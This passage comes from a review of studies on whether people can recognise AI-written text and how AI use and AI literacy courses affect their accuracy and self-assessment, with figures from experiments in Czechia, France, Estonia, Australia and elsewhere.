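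Czech readers with feedback scored ten points higher than the best-trained American readers, but about half of that gap existed without any training, since untrained Czech readers scored 55% and untrained American readers 50%. The Czech readers compared pairs of texts, which is usually easier. GPT-4o writes better than GPT-3, but its preference training may have given it more uniform habits for readers to learn. Models also learn from much less Czech than English, so their Czech may sound less natural. Genre is a less likely explanation, because each American reader saw only one kind of text, which should have made the signs of AI writing easier to learn.

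The rest of the gap may come from the amount of practice. The Czech readers saw 17 answers, while the Americans saw at most three, and none during the test.

Feedback doesn't always help, though. It made no difference in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, perhaps because the profiles were too short for people to learn much from.

Readers may also need a reason to use the feedback. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues had university students play a game in which each passage began as human writing and a language model usually took over partway through. Players guessed where the change came, then saw the answer. Students who earned the same course credit whatever their score did not improve with practice. Students who had a detailed guide, and whose credit depended on their score, did improve. Seeing the answers was not enough for the first group, but the experiment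 can't separate the effect of the guide from the effect of the credit.

### What ordinary use teaches

People who use chatbots every day see a lot of AI text, but nobody tests whether they can recognize it. In the Czech experiment, frequent AI users recognized AI text no better than people who rarely used AI. The readers who identified it almost perfectly in the study by Russell and colleagues were editors and writers who worked closely with AI wording, whereas the Czech researchers asked only how often people used AI. Use doesn't seem to teach people how chatbots work either, since regular users in the Searchlight poll were about as likely as everyone else to think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

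People can also misjudge how well they do with AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 LSAT logic questions and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got about 13 right on average, three more than people in an earlier study who had answered the same questions without AI, but they thought they had got about 17 right. A second experiment, which paid 452 people for judging their own performance accurately, had similar results.

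Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. Because people rated their own knowledge, the result may partly reflect confident people giving themselves high marks for everything, and may not mean that learning about AI makes people worse judges of themselves.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, uses this study and others to argue that AI separates the quality of people's work from their understanding, which normally go together. A novice's essay usually looks like a novice's work, which reminds the writer how much they have to learn. With AI, the same person can produce work that looks expert. Koch thinks that people then judge their ability by the work, so their confidence rises with its quality while their understanding rises much less.

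Koch's main evidence about understanding is a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 students. Students who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse on a later test without it. A version of the chatbot designed to protect learning largely avoided this harm. Koch acknowledges that the evidence covers few kinds of task and that several of the studies bear on only part of the argument. The LSAT experiments, for example, measured how people judged their scores but not what they understood.

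Bad advice can also make people surer of themselves. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which a model got most of the questions wrong. People who had its advice got 9% of answers right, compared with 27% without it, yet they were about twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy raised their score only to 16%.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people that provides evidence against Koch's argument. Participants worked with or without AI, then predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Both groups underestimated their scores, by about half a question for those who had used AI and nearly one question for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups were also about equally good at telling which of their answers were right. These results may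 be compatible with those of Fernandes and colleagues, who asked people to judge work they had done with a chatbot rather than predict how they would do on a later test.

### Courses that teach people about AI

Many evaluations of AI courses ask people how much they think they know, which is a poor measure of what they have learned. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, so self-ratings explained at most about 6% of the variation in test scores.

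Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier teaching about AI is associated with more balanced self-assessment. But a group that overrated itself appeared only among the teachers who had received such teaching, and it made up 75 of those 186 teachers. Teachers were not randomly assigned to the earlier courses, so the courses may not have caused either pattern.

Trials that measured behavior have had mixed results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where they practiced judging and improving questions to a chatbot. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

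| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the incomplete question as given | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up after using one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils had not practised these science tasks in the workshop, so they were applying a general habit. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately than the other pupils did. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and some of the difference may come from the pupils' ability in science. Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and knowledge did not predict how well they did.

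Among pupils who did not take the workshop, those who rewrote a suggested question that was already complete tended to get worse results. Doubting the suggested question helped only if pupils knew what a good question needed.

A much shorter lesson seems to have made students more doubtful without teaching them that skill. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a text on how ChatGPT works and fails or a brief introduction to it. The students then solved eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

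Those who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, a reliable difference. Overall, they decided correctly on 57% of the suggestions, and the other group on 63%. Even so, they were more likely to say that they now knew how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. With so few students, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. However, Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

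Teaching can make people more selective about when to use AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without university degrees to a control group or to see an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask higher-risk questions was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change. The trial did not measure what people went on to ask.

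*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model being trained. They rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The researchers suggest this was because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations.

### Trying or watching a current system

Nobody seems to have shown people a current chatbot at work and then measured whether their predictions about its abilities became more accurate. The closest evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who used practice texts to show people what a then-new model could write. Many untrained readers had underestimated it. One took mistakes as a sign of a machine, explaining that "Usually AI has terrible grammer".

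After practice on single texts, the share of readers' comments about what machines can or can't write fell from 28% to 17.5%, and the share about a text's content doubled to 50%. Readers also became more willing to believe that a machine had written a text. Practice therefore seems to have changed their expectations, though it barely improved their accuracy. The evidence is from samples of 150 comments per group, and readers were not asked to predict what GPT-3 could do.

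People can use an AI system and still misjudge it. In the LSAT experiment, people used ChatGPT on 20 questions but overestimated their scores by four points, because they got no feedback on which answers were wrong.

### Whether the lessons last and carry over

The Czech readers learned to recognize one model at one setting in a single session. The researchers did not test them later or on another model. A sign that works for one model can fail for the next, as length did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

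*Beyond Detection* (2026) is more hopeful, and argues that educators and students should learn to spot AI text. It cites a test by Russell and colleagues in which readers also recognized text from the newly released o1-pro. But one of the five readers missed most of the o1-pro articles.

Practice can also tire people. In the news experiment *Can Humans Tell?*, performance declined after about 30 items. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) reports that people got worse at spotting fake news over a long session while their judgments of AI authorship held steady. The paper also suggests that participants learned to detect AI text early on, because their average ratings shifted before settling. This shift is weak evidence of learning, since the ratings did not distinguish human from AI texts overall.

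Even a reader who always recognized AI writing would need to judge whether it was true. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. The accurate one scored 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and the strongly pseudoscientific one 3.36.

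About 62% of the students recognized that AI was involved, but their average credibility rating (4.11) was nearly the same as that of students who thought two people were talking (4.18). Students who were more willing to admit that their own views on health might be wrong found the pseudoscience less credible, but were no better at recognizing AI. Each student read only one conversation and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest link between recognizing AI and judging its claims.
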